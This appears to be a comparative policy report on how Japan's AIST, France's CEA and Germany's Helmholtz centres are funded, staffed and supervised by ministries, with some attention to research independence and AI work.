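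Until the 1970s the laboratories helped Japanese companies absorb imported technology. In the 1980s American critics accused Japan of living off other countries' basic research, so the laboratories turned to basic research and hired people with doctorates. They became more like universities, with researchers who guarded their own territory and rarely worked in teams. The move to Tsukuba also took many of them away from industry. After Japan's economic bubble burst, companies complained that the laboratories were wasting taxes on academic work, while the unions wanted researchers to have more independence. Ministry officials had always answered such criticism on the researchers' behalf, but Sawa wanted the researchers to face it themselves.

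There were two main reasons for merging the laboratories. First, a laboratory with 50 staff could hardly have paid for its own administration. Second, each laboratory had a fixed quota of posts, so when a researcher left, it was very hard to move the post to a growing field such as computing or biology. The agency system abolished the quotas, and one large institute could make more use of this freedom than 15 small ones.

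Sawa met less resistance to the merger than expected. The unions opposed the agency system, but they did not fight hard against a single agency because separate agencies would have split their organisation. Researchers at the largest laboratory hoped to win a bigger share of the combined budget. The Geological Survey pointed to its long history, but had nobody with enough administrative experience to run a separate agency.

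AIST received its land, buildings and patents from the state as capital. RIETI, the ministry's economics institute, became an agency at the same time but borrowed a floor of a ministry building. The lifts and corridors still belonged to the state, and the two sides argued about who should lock the doors.

After independence, AIST also had to divide up its own budget and write its own personnel rules, which the finance ministry and other central offices had largely done before. Researchers who had resisted control by the ministry began to ask for its officials back, and some called the administrative work "chores". Sawa thought this work needed good researchers, but each one who moved into management weakened the laboratory they left.

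### Why the staff left the civil service

AIST's staff were still civil servants when it opened in April 2001. The ministry had argued for this in a paper that relied on the Geological Survey and the measurement laboratory, whose work seemed to need a public body. Sawa found the general case unconvincing, arguing that civil-servant status mattered mainly because it restricted labour rights such as the right to strike. In Sawa's view, the state could justify that restriction only where a one-day stoppage would seriously harm the public, and a stoppage in research would not. But the general law required the government to respect existing good labour relations, which left room for political bargaining.

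RIETI's staff were outside the civil service from the start, and Sawa, who had become its research director, could see the difference this made. RIETI offered a Japanese economist with a doctorate from Columbia University higher pay than a consulting firm had, but the economist chose an American university for its research environment. AIST could not easily have made such an offer, although the episode also suggests that freedom to set pay is not enough to attract a recruit.

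AIST's staff lost their civil-servant status on 1 April 2005, at the start of its second goal period, under an amendment parliament passed in June 2004. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology* (1999), they transferred automatically, and their years in the civil service counted towards retirement pay. Their union came under ordinary labour law. Staff must still keep official secrets, even after they leave, and the criminal law still treats them as public officials, for instance on bribery.

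AIST left the civil service mainly so that people could move more freely between the institute, universities and companies. When university and AIST staff were all civil servants, a researcher could hold a post at both, but that arrangement no longer fitted once the national universities left the civil service, a year before AIST. *産総研 TODAY* (2005), the institute's magazine, reports that the new status allowed secondments to companies, wider permission for outside jobs, and AIST's own recruitment in place of the national civil service examination. AIST's president at the time, Yoshikawa Hiroyuki, added that civil service rules had imposed a single pattern of work on people with very different lives.

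AIST used some of these freedoms quickly. In April 2005, 495 people sat its first entrance examination. AIST interviewed candidates from this group and some people who had passed the national examination, then accepted nine researchers and 16 administrators. But by that September, no AIST researcher had yet gone on secondment to a company.

The change was also part of a wider policy. In December 2004 the government decided to take about 8,300 more staff at research and education agencies out of the civil service, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「平成17年度末までに中期目標期間が終了する独立行政法人の見直しについて」の行政改革推進本部決定* (2004).

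### Three types of agency since 2015

The general law at first applied much the same rules to a mint, a museum and a physics laboratory. Its main aim was efficiency, which suits a mint better than a laboratory, where experiments may fail. Parliament amended the law in 2014, and since April 2015 there have been three types of agency.

| Type | Period of its goals | Purpose under the law | Staff | Example |
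|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency managed under medium-term objectives | 3–5 years | Varied, good public services | Not civil servants | RIETI |
| National research and development agency | 5–7 years | The greatest possible research results | Not civil servants | AIST |
| Agency engaged in administrative execution | 1 year | Accurate and reliable work under close state direction | Civil servants | The Mint |

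The minister's goals for research agencies must now cover "maximising" research results as well as efficiency. The Forestry Agency's *独立行政法人通則法（抄）* (1999), an extract from the amended law, lists research results before efficiency. The longer goal period of five to seven years is probably more useful to researchers than the new wording, since it gives them time to build a laboratory and get results from it. The minister must also consult a council on research, which may include foreign scientists.

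### What designation adds

Japan had 26 national research and development agencies in April 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *研究開発法人の一覧* (2025). A 2016 special measures law gives three of them the higher status of "designated" agency. The Cabinet Office's *特定国立研究開発法人特別措置法の概要* lists these as AIST, the National Institute for Materials Science and RIKEN, a large institute for the natural sciences.

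The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, *特定国立研究開発法人による研究開発等の促進に関する特別措置法案要綱*, bases designation on a broad criterion, an agency's research record and organisation taken together. Designation does not depend on the agency's size or on how much the state needs its work. Japan's space and atomic energy agencies, the nearest counterparts to the German Aerospace Center and the nuclear side of CEA, are both national research agencies without the designation.

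Designated status gives the central government more control over AIST. The prime minister drafts a basic policy for the three designated agencies after hearing from the government's science council, and the cabinet approves it. The industry minister must follow this policy and consult the council when setting AIST's goals. The Cabinet Office's *特定国立研究開発法人による研究開発等の促進に関する特別措置法の概要* (2016) describes two further ministerial powers. If science or technology changes sharply in Japan or abroad, the minister can ask a designated agency to respond without waiting for the next goal period. A sudden advance in AI would qualify. The minister can also dismiss an agency's head if world-class results seem unlikely and it would be wrong to leave that person in charge.

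The Cabinet of Japan's *特定国立研究開発法人による研究開発等を促進するための基本的な方針* (2016), the first basic policy under the law, tells ministers to be careful when making urgent requests of agencies or dismissing their heads. A minister who makes an urgent request should consult experts and the agency's head, try to find the money, and promptly add the request to the agency's goals. Before dismissing a head, the minister should consider whether milder steps would work, such as changing the goals or ordering improvements. The policy describes the power of dismissal as a counterpart to the strong powers that heads of designated agencies have.

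In return, designated agencies get more freedom over pay. When they set their pay rules, they must consider the need to secure people of outstanding international ability. Under a footnote in the same cabinet policy, other research agencies may consider this too, so designation makes compulsory what was already allowed. Under a 2008 research law, research agencies were also already supposed to offer better pay to excellent researchers where necessary.

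Designation does not guarantee funding or exempt an agency from the general law. In 2016 the government promised to consider easing purchasing rules and to review the cuts to operating grants, but the law itself changed neither. A government that copied this status would therefore mainly tie its research agencies more closely to national strategy, and would give them only a little more freedom.

### The yearly cut and the permanent posts

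An agency's main income is its operating grant. The state does not specify how the agency must spend it, and Sawa names two advantages over an ordinary ministry budget: the agency can move money between purposes and carry it over into the next year. In exchange, the government expects the agency to become a little more efficient every year and reduces the grant accordingly.

AIST's first plan set each year's grant by adjusting the previous year's for three factors: a 1% efficiency cut, consumer price inflation (which the plan put at zero), and a 4% increase for policy priorities. Together these would raise the grant by about 3% a year, so a grant of ¥100 would reach about ¥116 after five years. The efficiency cut alone would reduce it to about ¥95 after five years and ¥82 after twenty.

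The main criticism is that these yearly cuts gradually reduce the number of permanent posts. Growth in total funding does not fully answer this criticism, because the efficiency cut came every year and was nearly the same for all agencies, whereas the increase depended on politics. Sawa warned in 2001 that AIST would in practice have to request its money every year, within the ministry's overall spending limit. An institute that hires a researcher for 30 years cannot rely on an increase it may lose next year, so it is safer to spend such money on fixed-term staff.

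AIST lost its vacant posts before the formula applied, because the finance authorities removed such posts when a body became an agency. It therefore started with the 3,230 full-time staff it had, of whom 260 were on fixed terms. Its plan kept the total at 3,230 throughout the first period. Four out of five newly hired researchers were on fixed terms.

AIST had 3,082 permanent staff in March 2026, 148 fewer than its 2001 total, a fall of about 5%. But if the 2026 figure excludes everyone on a fixed term, it should be compared with the 2,970 staff in 2001 who were not on fixed terms, which gives a rise of about 4%. Neither comparison shows a collapse, though the number could have dropped lower in between, since it had risen over the previous year. The criticism looks stronger when temporary staff are included, because they outnumbered permanent staff in March 2025.

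Employment law also makes it easier to keep researchers on temporary contracts. Most Japanese workers can demand permanent employment after more than five years on repeated fixed-term contracts. The *Act on Improving the Capacity, and the Efficient Promotion of Research* (2008, Japanese Law Translation) raises this to ten years for researchers at research agencies and universities.

The government has partly accepted the criticism. In its 2016 policy, it called operating grants indispensable and promised to provide them reliably. It also promised to consider efficiency targets better suited to the designated agencies, provided they kept improving how they were run, but it did not promise to end the cuts.

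The government has also pushed AIST to earn more elsewhere. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *（独）産業技術総合研究所 中期目標期間（第２期）終了時における組織・業務全般の見直し当初案（概要）*, an early draft of the review at the end of AIST's second period, suggested that outside funders might pay part of permanent staff's salaries, in line with the time they spent on outside projects. AIST's *平成28年度計画*, its plan for the year to March 2017, later set a target of tripling annual company funding from about ¥4.6 billion to ¥13.8 billion by March 2020. In the year to March 2025, AIST won about ¥44.2 billion from all outside sources, public and private.

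Outside income can support permanent posts only if funders pay the salaries of permanent staff and keep renewing their support. A large institute can spread the risk of losing funders over hundreds of projects. But a researcher whose salary comes partly from a company has less time for work that no company will pay for, such as a geological survey.

### AIST, a national university and the Mint

AIST's legal form is similar to that of Japan's national universities. The universities are governed by a separate law, passed in 2003, but they too have legal personality, operating grants and goals set by a minister. Researchers have much the same legal status at both, since neither employs its staff as civil servants and the same ten-year limit on fixed-term contracts applies.

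AIST differs from a national university mainly in who controls it and what its work is for. The industry minister chooses AIST's president and should normally advertise the post. The education minister appoints a national university's nominee as its president, and must take the university's views into account when setting its goals. AIST's own act lists its tasks and provides penalties if AIST does anything else. Its research task, "science and technology in mining and industry", is wide enough to cover AI research, but the act also requires specific services, such as setting measurement standards.

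The Mint is an agency for administrative execution, a type much closer to a ministry. Agencies of this type work to yearly goals, under state instructions or other close state involvement. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *独立行政法人の制度・組織改革のイメージ*, a sketch of the reform, they do work that cannot be allowed to stop. Their researchers are civil servants. They can hire foreign researchers but cannot appoint one as head, deputy head or head of a branch office. AIST, by contrast, recruits regardless of nationality.

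The agency types do not match the nature of the work as neatly as the legal definitions suggest. AIST carries out official inspections under the Measurement Act, which looks like administrative execution, but its staff are not civil servants. They are still subject to the duty of secrecy and the criminal law on public officials, so Japan has been able to give official tasks to a research agency without returning its staff to the civil service.

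## How ministries control the three bodies

The main ways ministers can steer a legally separate body are to choose its head, put people on its board, set its goals, and attach conditions to its funding. The French government uses all four on CEA. Japan's industry ministry relies mostly on goals and yearly grades for AIST, while German ministries work mainly through a centre's supervisory body and its budget plan.

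### Choosing CEA's head

CEA has four supervising ministers, responsible for energy, research, industry and defence, but the president of the Republic chooses its administrator-general. The economic affairs committees of both houses of Parliament question the candidate and vote. They can block the appointment only if at least three fifths of their combined votes are against it. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 123* (2025) records the hearing of Anne-Isabelle Etienvre on 9 July 2025. The Council of Ministers appointed her two days later, according to CEA (2025).

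Etienvre is a particle physicist who had worked at CEA for more than twenty years and had advised the research minister from June 2022 to November 2023. A head with this background knows what ministers need from CEA, but may be less willing to contradict former colleagues.

The administrator-general serves for four years and can serve a second term, so one who wants to stay has a reason to keep the government content. Under the decree in the Bulletin officiel des armées, the supervising ministers must also approve the choice of a deputy, and the defence minister must approve the choice of the director who runs the weapons work.

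### The board and the meeting before it

CEA's board has 18 members. Seven represent the state: the administrator-general and six people whom the government appoints, most of them on the proposal of a particular minister. The government also appoints five outside experts, and the staff elect the other six members. The state's representatives are therefore three votes short of a majority, but the government chooses 12 of the 18 members.

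CEA's management and the supervising ministries always prepare the important decisions before the board meets, and in practice this matters more than the votes. The outside board members Hcéres interviewed knew about this preparation, but they were happy with the papers they received and did not regard the board as a rubber stamp. Hcéres recommended giving board members a larger part in strategy and suggested adding cybersecurity and AI to their agenda.

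CEA is typical of French public bodies in this respect. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des finances* (Mattei, 2026), a report to the National Assembly on Mattei's own bill, describes "pre-board" meetings where an agency's managers negotiate with its supervising authorities. The board often meets straight afterwards and ratifies the result. The ministries' refusal of the pay concession at CEA's June 2026 board meeting fits this pattern.

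Mattei's bill would let the state's representatives veto board decisions. To show why they need this power, the report mainly cites the national sports agency, where six representatives of the supervising authorities sit with 25 other members. The case for a veto is much weaker at CEA because the government appoints two thirds of the board.

Mattei also observes that some ministries take little part in supervising their agencies because they no longer have the expertise to follow the work in detail. State representatives can also be at a disadvantage against board members who know the field better. Such a ministry can still refuse money or block an appointment, but it cannot easily tell whether the technical advice it receives is right. A ministry therefore still needs some scientists of its own, even when it has an outside research establishment.

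Other committees deal with the largest decisions. A commitments committee, with members from CEA and the ministries for energy, research, industry and the budget, examines major civil investments and advises the board. A joint committee of three people from the defence ministry and three from CEA reviews the nuclear weapons programmes, and only the prime minister can override its opinion. The Atomic Energy Committee, which the prime minister chairs, meets at least once a year on civil work and once on defence. Hcéres describes the Nuclear Policy Council, which is under the president of the Republic, as particularly active since 2023. CEA's head sits on both the Atomic Energy Committee and the Nuclear Policy Council, so CEA also influences the government.

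### A contract that binds one side

The state sets most of CEA's civil goals in a performance contract, the latest of which covered 2021 to 2025. According to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Le COP 2021-2025 du CEA en bref*, it had seven strategic aims and four themes, such as nuclear safety and good research practice, that applied to all of CEA's work. The full text, which CEA published, ends with tables of milestones and indicators.

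CEA's management turns the contract into yearly agreements with each of its directors, and its executive committee checks the agreements' milestones every month. The directors signed in mid-May in 2019, but by 2023 they were signing in early February. Hcéres concluded that CEA had put the contract into effect, so the contract's goals did influence what managers worked on.

Mattei notes that performance contracts commit an agency to results but do not commit the government to any funding in return. CEA's accounts show that its main civil grant fell by about 10% in 2025, the last year of the contract, from €1,316 million to €1,191 million. Helmholtz is better placed because the governments' pact at least sets a target for its funding.

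CEA does not appear to have published a successor to its 2021–2025 contract. The French research funding agency, ANR, signed its contract for 2026–2030 on 17 December 2025 (ANR, 2025). Only 30% of the state's agencies had an up-to-date contract in 2025, partly because of the number of ministries that have to sign. The managers of the national housing agency told Mattei that their contract was ready but that too many supervising authorities had to approve it. French administrative guidance advises against sharing supervision among several ministries, but CEA is supervised in this way.

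The government is also supposed to send the head of each agency a mission letter with personal objectives, but CEA's head did not receive one in 2025, when the post changed hands. The government still constrained CEA through budget talks and pre-board meetings. Outsiders are the most affected, because they have no current public document against which to judge CEA's work.

### Three grants for one civil budget

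Three ministries fund CEA's recurring civil grant, each through a separate programme in the state budget. The research and energy ministries pay most of it, and the defence ministry pays a smaller part for research with both civil and military uses.

Hcéres was surprised by this arrangement and recommended that the state and CEA look into merging the three grants. CEA has spent several years getting its divisions to work together, and a project that combines batteries, chips and basic physics does not fit neatly into one ministry's programme. Many other French research bodies have several supervising ministries but receive a single grant, and CEA already has one staff ceiling for all its civil work. Hcéres would keep separate funding for weapons, for dismantling old nuclear sites and for France's contribution to ITER, the international fusion reactor.

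The energy ministry can currently see what it pays for at CEA, and it might defend a merged grant less strongly in budget talks. Whichever ministry held the merged grant would also gain influence over the others. The recommended merger would make CEA easier to manage but could leave it more dependent on one minister.

Ministers can also steer CEA by tying money to a particular project. CEA's total resources rose by 2% in 2025 despite the cut to its main civil grant. Its income from sources other than state grants grew by €287 million, but would have fallen by about €38 million without an extra €325 million for the Jules Horowitz reactor, a research reactor under construction in southern France. Most of the extra money came from a tax on nuclear installations, and the rest from the electricity company EDF. So although CEA had more money in total, it probably had less that it could move between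 projects.

State inspectors also monitor CEA's finances. An order from the Ministères économiques et financiers (2026) appointed an armed forces controller to their mission from 1 August 2026, to replace another armed forces controller. Even the economy ministry's inspection of CEA therefore includes someone with a defence background.

### The high commissioner changes sides

France also has a high commissioner for atomic energy, who advises the government on the science and technology of nuclear power and weapons. The law used to place the commissioner alongside CEA's administrator-general, as Leseul and colleagues explain in an amendment to the 2024 nuclear safety bill. The commissioner then advised both the administrator-general and the government, and could propose changes to CEA's scientific direction.

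By April 2023 the post of High Commissioner for Atomic Energy had been empty for more than three months. That July the Nuclear Policy Council decided to attach it to the prime minister, and Vincent Berger took over on 13 September. In reply to a deputy's question (Hetzel, in *Vacance du poste de Haut-Commissaire à l'énergie atomique*), the government explained that the commissioner would help to coordinate nuclear policy and prepare the council's meetings. The post had by then been vacant for more than seven months. The vacancy left ministers without a commissioner's advice, though nothing suggests that they left the post empty for that reason.

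A decree of December 2023 and a law of May 2024 completed the change. The commissioner now belongs to the prime minister's general secretariat for defence and national security and no longer advises CEA's head. The Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 5 mars 2024* (2024) gave the post of deputy commissioner to the official in charge of the nuclear industry at the government's energy and climate directorate.

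Under the final text of the law published by the Sénat, the commissioner assesses the state of civil nuclear activities, including research, every year. Parliamentary committees can ask the commissioner to appear before them. Leseul and colleagues had also wanted the assessment to cover how far France was meeting its civil nuclear policy goals, but the final text leaves this out. It also does not require the commissioner to publish the assessment.

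The move has made the commissioner more independent of CEA but less independent of the government. It makes the commissioner better placed to give ministers a second opinion on CEA's work, because the commissioner no longer works alongside CEA's head. It is less helpful when ministers or the public need to hear that the government's own policy is failing.

The reform also left the commissioner chairing CEA's scientific council, at least until Hcéres reported in October 2025. Hcéres considered this unsuitable because the commissioner is appointed by the government and advises it, whereas the council is meant to give CEA scientific advice. The council had 24 appointed members, none of them from abroad, and examined only one subject a year. Hcéres found it too large for thorough discussion and recommended bringing its membership and role into line with normal practice. Hcéres thought the scientific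 councils of CEA's divisions, which have international members, worked well. The weakness is in the central council, the one that could question CEA's overall priorities.

### One cycle at AIST

The industry minister appoints AIST's president and auditors, and the president appoints the directors who help run it. AIST has no board with seats for ministries, so the minister's control depends mostly on the cycle of goals and grades in the general law on agencies.

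The present cycle runs from April 2025 to March 2032. It began with the minister setting goals for the seven years. The minister had to follow the cabinet's policy for designated agencies, hear from the council on research, and consult both the finance minister and an evaluation committee in another ministry, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

AIST then wrote a plan with a budget for reaching the goals, and the minister approved it. Before each financial year, AIST also draws up a yearly plan, which it must send to the minister and publish. This plan does not need approval, which lets AIST make some changes to its methods from year to year without renegotiating its goals.

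After each year, AIST assesses its own work and sends the results to the ministry. The minister then decides the official grades, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. B is the standard grade and means that the agency is working steadily and producing the results expected of it. S and A are for outstanding results, C means that the agency needs to improve, and D means that it needs a fundamental rethink.

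A low grade does not automatically reduce the grant. AIST has to use the results in its plans and publish how it has done so, and the minister can order improvements. AIST faces a greater threat at the end of the cycle, when the minister reviews whether each of its tasks, and AIST itself, should continue. The minister makes a provisional assessment before the last year ends, so that it can influence the next set of goals.

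One problem is that the same minister sets the goals, chooses the president and awards the grades. The evaluation committee in the other ministry can comment on the grades and on the final review, which provides a limited check. Another problem is that some work is easier to grade. The ministry could compare AIST's funding from companies with the old target, but it has no such measure for a geological survey that may prove useful in thirty years. A president who wants good grades may therefore give the survey less attention.

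### The budget plan at the German Aerospace Center

No German minister sets goals for a Helmholtz centre and grades it in this way. The federal government has a voice in the supervisory bodies of the institutions it funds permanently, and the responsible federal ministry must approve each institution's budget plan every year, according to the government's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026), a bill about pay at other research institutes.

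A senate of government representatives and people from science and industry supervises the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Ministries can use their seats to question the executive board and argue for or against its plans, but they must do so in front of members who do not work for them, which makes it harder to instruct the board privately.

DLR's management prepares the budget plan, which sets out expected income and planned spending. The research ministry, which is now responsible for DLR, must approve it. Refusing approval would be drastic, because it could hold up the grant for the whole centre. The threat of refusal is probably more useful for negotiating the plan than for punishing one laboratory.

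A ministry also has limited power over how Helmholtz money is divided. The Helmholtz Association's own senate recommends how much each research programme should get, and its members include federal and state representatives as well as people from science, industry and other research organisations. A minister who wanted to end a line of research at DLR would have to win over many of these members or wait for the next outside review of the programme.

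### Could a ministry bury an unwelcome finding?

If a team finds a serious danger in a technology that its minister has promised to support, the ministry might want to suppress the finding. Actual cases of suppression are hard to find, partly because unpublished results leave little trace, but the rules show where a ministry could apply pressure.

The 2016 decree gives ministers no power to approve or forbid a scientific paper at CEA. But it gives the task of publishing to CEA as an institution, so a minister who wanted to block a paper would only need to persuade CEA's management. That management needs the ministers' goodwill for its budget and meets them before important board decisions. Board members who objected could not go public, because the decree forbids them to disclose the board's deliberations to outsiders. The scientific council sends its opinions to the board, the Atomic Energy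 Committee and the four supervising ministers, and has no duty to publish them. A blocked finding could still become public at a parliamentary hearing with the high commissioner, if the commissioner knew about it and a committee asked.

The French government has been open about wanting full control in defence. When it merged the civil nuclear safety bodies into one independent regulator, it kept their defence experts out. According to the bill's impact study, published by the Sénat, the government had to keep complete control of the resources for nuclear deterrence, which was incompatible with a regulator's independence. The law made CEA the experts' employer and placed them with the defence ministry for at least three years. The government evidently did not think that employment by CEA would weaken its control, which suggests that CEA's legal form would not guarantee an AI body's freedom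 to publish results that embarrass ministers.

AIST's minister has less day-to-day power, since the general law allows direct orders only in limited cases, such as when an agency breaks the law or runs its work so badly that it harms the public. Spreading results is also one of AIST's legal tasks, so a demand to suppress a finding would be hard to justify. A minister could still signal that the president's reappointment or the next set of goals depended on compliance. Neither the general law nor AIST's own act gives its researchers a personal right to publish. The conflict of interest is sharper than at CEA, because the same minister promotes Japanese industry and supervises the institute that might find fault with that industry's products.

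German researchers have the best protection, because Article 5 of the constitution guarantees freedom of research. Following a 2008 Federal Labour Court judgment, the explanatory notes to the 2026 bill define a research institution as one that can choose its methods freely and normally publishes its results. This definition applies to the institutes the bill would newly cover, but Article 5 also protects research at DLR. A ministry that ordered DLR to withhold a paper would risk a constitutional dispute, and could more easily refuse to fund the next study. It would also have more say over work it had commissioned, since the contract might let it see the results first or delay publication.

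## Programme funding and evaluation in the Helmholtz Association

German ministries mainly use programme-oriented funding to influence what the Helmholtz centres study. Under this system, most of the centres' basic funding goes to research programmes, many of them shared by several centres, and outside experts review each programme before every new funding period. Before the 2001 reform, the federal government and the host state negotiated with each centre separately and funded it as a whole.

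### Why the governments changed the system

By the late 1990s the centres had few links with one another or with the universities, and they hardly competed for money. The Helmholtz Association described them this way in *Die Programmorientierte Förderung der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft* (2010), a defence of the new system. The German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments, also made better links its main demand in a press release on its review of the centres (Wissenschaftsrat, 2001).

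Some proposals went further. In 1995 two authors proposed a "research market" in which centres would compete for project money and institutes would exist only for a limited time. Others suggested merging the centres into a holding company, or separating the health centres on the model of the US National Institutes of Health. According to the Wissenschaftsrat's *Empfehlungen zur Weiterentwicklung der Programmorientierten Förderung der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft* (2015), the centres and the states would probably not have agreed to a reform that ended the centres' legal independence.

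As a compromise, the reviews and funding recommendations apply to programmes, but the money still goes to centres, whose directors have to keep them solvent. A director is therefore supposed to cooperate with other centres on a shared programme while competing with them for its budget.

Shortly before the reform, the association gave up its centre for mathematics and computing, GMD, to the Fraunhofer Society. The association also dropped its plan for a separate research field for information and communication technology. It had no field called Information until the period that began in 2021.

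### Five funding periods

| Period | Years | Length | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | From 2003, in stages | Five years | Plans only |
| Second | 2009/10 to 2013/14 | Five years | Plans only |
| Third | 2014/15 to 2020 | Five years planned, six or seven in practice | Plans only, with 432 reviewers |
| Fourth | 2021 to 2027 | Seven years | Past work, with about 600 experts; plans, with six panels |
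| Fifth | 2028 to 2034 | Seven years | Past work in 2025; plans in 2026 |

The third period started with a five-year budget of about €12.8 billion. The largest programme, which studies materials and living matter with large instruments, had about €2.4 billion, and the smallest, on technology and society, had €67 million. Basic funding was about €4.1 billion in 2024, the middle year of the seven-year fourth period, which suggests a total of around €29 billion for the period. If about 85% of this goes through the programmes, as in 2013, they receive roughly €25 billion.

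The seven-year period and the separate review of past work both follow the Wissenschaftsrat's 2015 recommendations. The number of programmes fell from 30 in the third period to 19 in the fourth.

### From policy goals to a grant

The procedure for 2028–2034 has five steps. *Outlook Towards PoF V*, by the physicists Heinemann and Engel, reproduces them from the official rules. The Helmholtz Senate confirmed these rules in October 2022, more than five years before the funding starts.

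In the first step, the centres in each of the six fields discuss their strategy together. The Matter research field, for example, had a strategy paper by October 2024.

The second step is the scientific evaluation, which took place in 2025. A panel, normally of no more than 20 people, visits a centre and grades its recent work in one field. Some reviewers attend every visit in the field so that the panels apply the same standards. In the previous round, about 600 experts from 27 countries sat on 34 panels between October 2017 and April 2018.

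In the third step, the federal and state governments settle their research policy goals for each field in a committee of funders chaired by the federal research minister, after long discussions with Helmholtz. The Wissenschaftsrat thought "target agreement" would be a more honest name for the result. It also found that the goals for the third period named many subjects to strengthen but almost none to cut. The only clear exception was nuclear fusion, whose budget the funders capped.

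Each centre's board also decides in this step how much of its existing staff and money to assign to each future programme. The Wissenschaftsrat described these "starting values" as the centres' decisive strategic choice, although no written procedure explained how boards made it. In the second period the funders planned faster growth for some fields than for others, which gave centres an incentive to place their work in the faster-growing fields. Once the boards have decided, scientists from the participating centres write a joint proposal for each programme.

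The fourth step is the strategic evaluation of these proposals. One international panel for each field grades every programme and its topics on their goals, the competence of the people involved and the work plan. The panel must explain any disagreement with the earlier grades for scientific quality. It also proposes how each topic's budget should grow.

The Senate turns the panels' proposals into funding recommendations. Its political members do not have a majority, and they can veto only the choice of the association's president. The funders then make the final decision and convert the recommended programme budgets into a yearly grant for each centre.

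By mid-2026 the fifth period had reached the strategic evaluation. Helmholtz Energy's *Strategic Evaluation 2026* (2026) describes a three-day review at which more than 100 scientists and directors from five centres presented their plans. Helmholtz Earth and Environment's *Societal Impact in PoF V* (2026) reports that experts began drafting guidelines in June on how to judge the field's research by its effects on society. A transition year follows in 2027.

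### The Information field

The field now called Information was called Key Technologies in the third period. Three centres took part, at Jülich, Karlsruhe and Geesthacht, all founded for nuclear research. The field had 108 reviewers, more than any other, and its budget grew quickly, although part of the increase came from reclassifying its supercomputers.

The 2017–2018 panels told Helmholtz that data science and expertise in AI methods were among its main challenges. For 2021 the centres reorganised the field around information, and Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin joined it. The field's centres proposed three programmes, covering computing and data, information processing in machines and brains, and the design of materials. All three involve AI, but none is devoted to it alone.

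The strategic panel praised the plans, especially the computing facilities and the work on quantum computing. The Helmholtz Association's *Program-oriented Funding* (2020) reports that the panel also wanted a special effort on software and algorithms and thought the field could respond faster to new developments.

The next panel met from 16 to 19 June 2026 under Antoine Petit of CNRS. Helmholtz Information's *Strategic Evaluation* (2026) lists ten panel members, including researchers from IBM and Stanford University and one from the drug research company Evotec.

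The rules for 2028–2034 link the panel's grades to money through three categories. Suppose that a topic in the Information field starts with €10 million a year and the field's budget grows by 3% a year:

| Category | Panel's verdict | Yearly growth | Budget after seven increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outstanding on all three criteria | More than 3% | More than €12.3 million |
| B | Very good | About 1.5% | About €11.1 million |
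| C | Some weaknesses | None, or a cut | €10 million or less |

A topic rated very good therefore falls behind the field average but still grows in cash terms. Panels also cannot put every topic in category A, because not all topics can grow faster than average. This should make the grades matter more than before. Grades rose in each of the first three periods, and by the third, reviewers hardly ever used the lower four of the seven grades.

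### How much money the reviews move

The reviews have moved little money between centres. In 2005 the federal audit office found no significant shifts in funding after the first round, and in 2011 it repeated its call for an outside evaluation. The Bundestag's budget committee then asked the research ministry for such an evaluation, and the ministry asked the Wissenschaftsrat to do it.

The Wissenschaftsrat found that reviews still moved only a small percentage of the total funding. The programme budget was due to grow by 48% after inflation between 2005 and 2018, and every centre was due to end the third period with more than it had at the start of the first. The rules allowed reviews to cut a centre's staff by up to 5% a year, but no review had led to a cut that large. Many Helmholtz scientists apparently felt that the old funding was continuing under a new name.

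The clearest shift in funding between centres may result more from politics than from reviews. The German Aerospace Center's share of the programme budget was due to rise from 13.1% to 15.5%, and the Wissenschaftsrat suspected that the centre's move to the economics ministry in 2005 had contributed. The centre is the only one in its field, Aeronautics, Space and Transport, so the field's programmes compete only with one another.

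Under the rules for 2028–2034, a strategic panel may change the starting values of topics, but these changes still may not move money from one centre to another. A centre's share of funding can therefore grow only gradually, if funding for its topics grows faster than funding for other centres' topics.

In its 2010 defence, the association cited changes that budget shares do not show. Jülich closed a research reactor after first-round reviewers recommended the closure. Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin ended its ion-beam materials research, and the most important experiments moved to the heavy-ion centre in Darmstadt. A biotechnology centre in Braunschweig gave up its other programmes to concentrate on infection, and changed its name to match.

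These large changes suggest that the reviews have influenced what centres do more than how much funding they receive, since a centre can make such changes while keeping its budget. However, Helmholtz chose the examples, and some old reactors might have closed without the reviews.

It is also unclear whether the system has improved the research. The Wissenschaftsrat commissioned an analysis of the centres' publications from 2002 to 2013. Centres published more with one another, but the increase was not clearly related to the number of programmes they shared. On average, other researchers cited the centres' papers about as often as papers from German universities. The analysis could not separate the effect of programme funding from that of other reforms in the same years.

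### Objections to the system

Critics object to the cost of the reviews. The association's head office spent about €1.8 million on reviews for the third period, or €1 for every €7,000 allocated. This is cheap, but it excludes the time the centres' own staff spent writing proposals of about 200 pages, twice as long as in the first round. If the centres spent even 0.1% of the programme money on preparation, that would add almost €13 million. The centres also had to report on their programmes, their own finances and the governments' growth pact, using partly different definitions.

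Helmholtz's main defence of the reviews is that they give programmes secure funding for several years and let outsiders see what the money achieves. Some programme leaders told the Wissenschaftsrat that a good grade also mattered for their reputation, so they had a stronger incentive to do well than the small sums alone would have given them.

A second worry is that reviewed programmes discourage unusual ideas. A scientist who needs a good grade has reason to propose work that reviewers already respect. The praise in the 2020 brochure does not settle this, because reviewers can praise a safe plan. Both sets of panels before the fourth period urged Helmholtz to leave room for "blue sky" research with no fixed purpose. In response, the rules for 2028–2034 direct reviewers to give fair credit to new subjects that have few results.

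From the start, Helmholtz also let each centre spend up to 20% of its programme money on subjects of its own choice. This share was calculated without counting money for instruments used mainly by outsiders. In 2013 these funds came to about €310 million. The centres considered them indispensable, but the Wissenschaftsrat found that the centres had mostly used the money to reinforce existing programmes. The centres replied that they had often needed it for rising running costs, such as fuel for research ships, until new rules covered these costs in the third period.

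In November 2023, twenty years after programme funding began, the ministries' committee of funders approved the rules for 2028–2034 but said that the ministries' policy goals still carried too little weight in steering research. It asked for concrete, measurable goals and regular checks on whether programmes met them.

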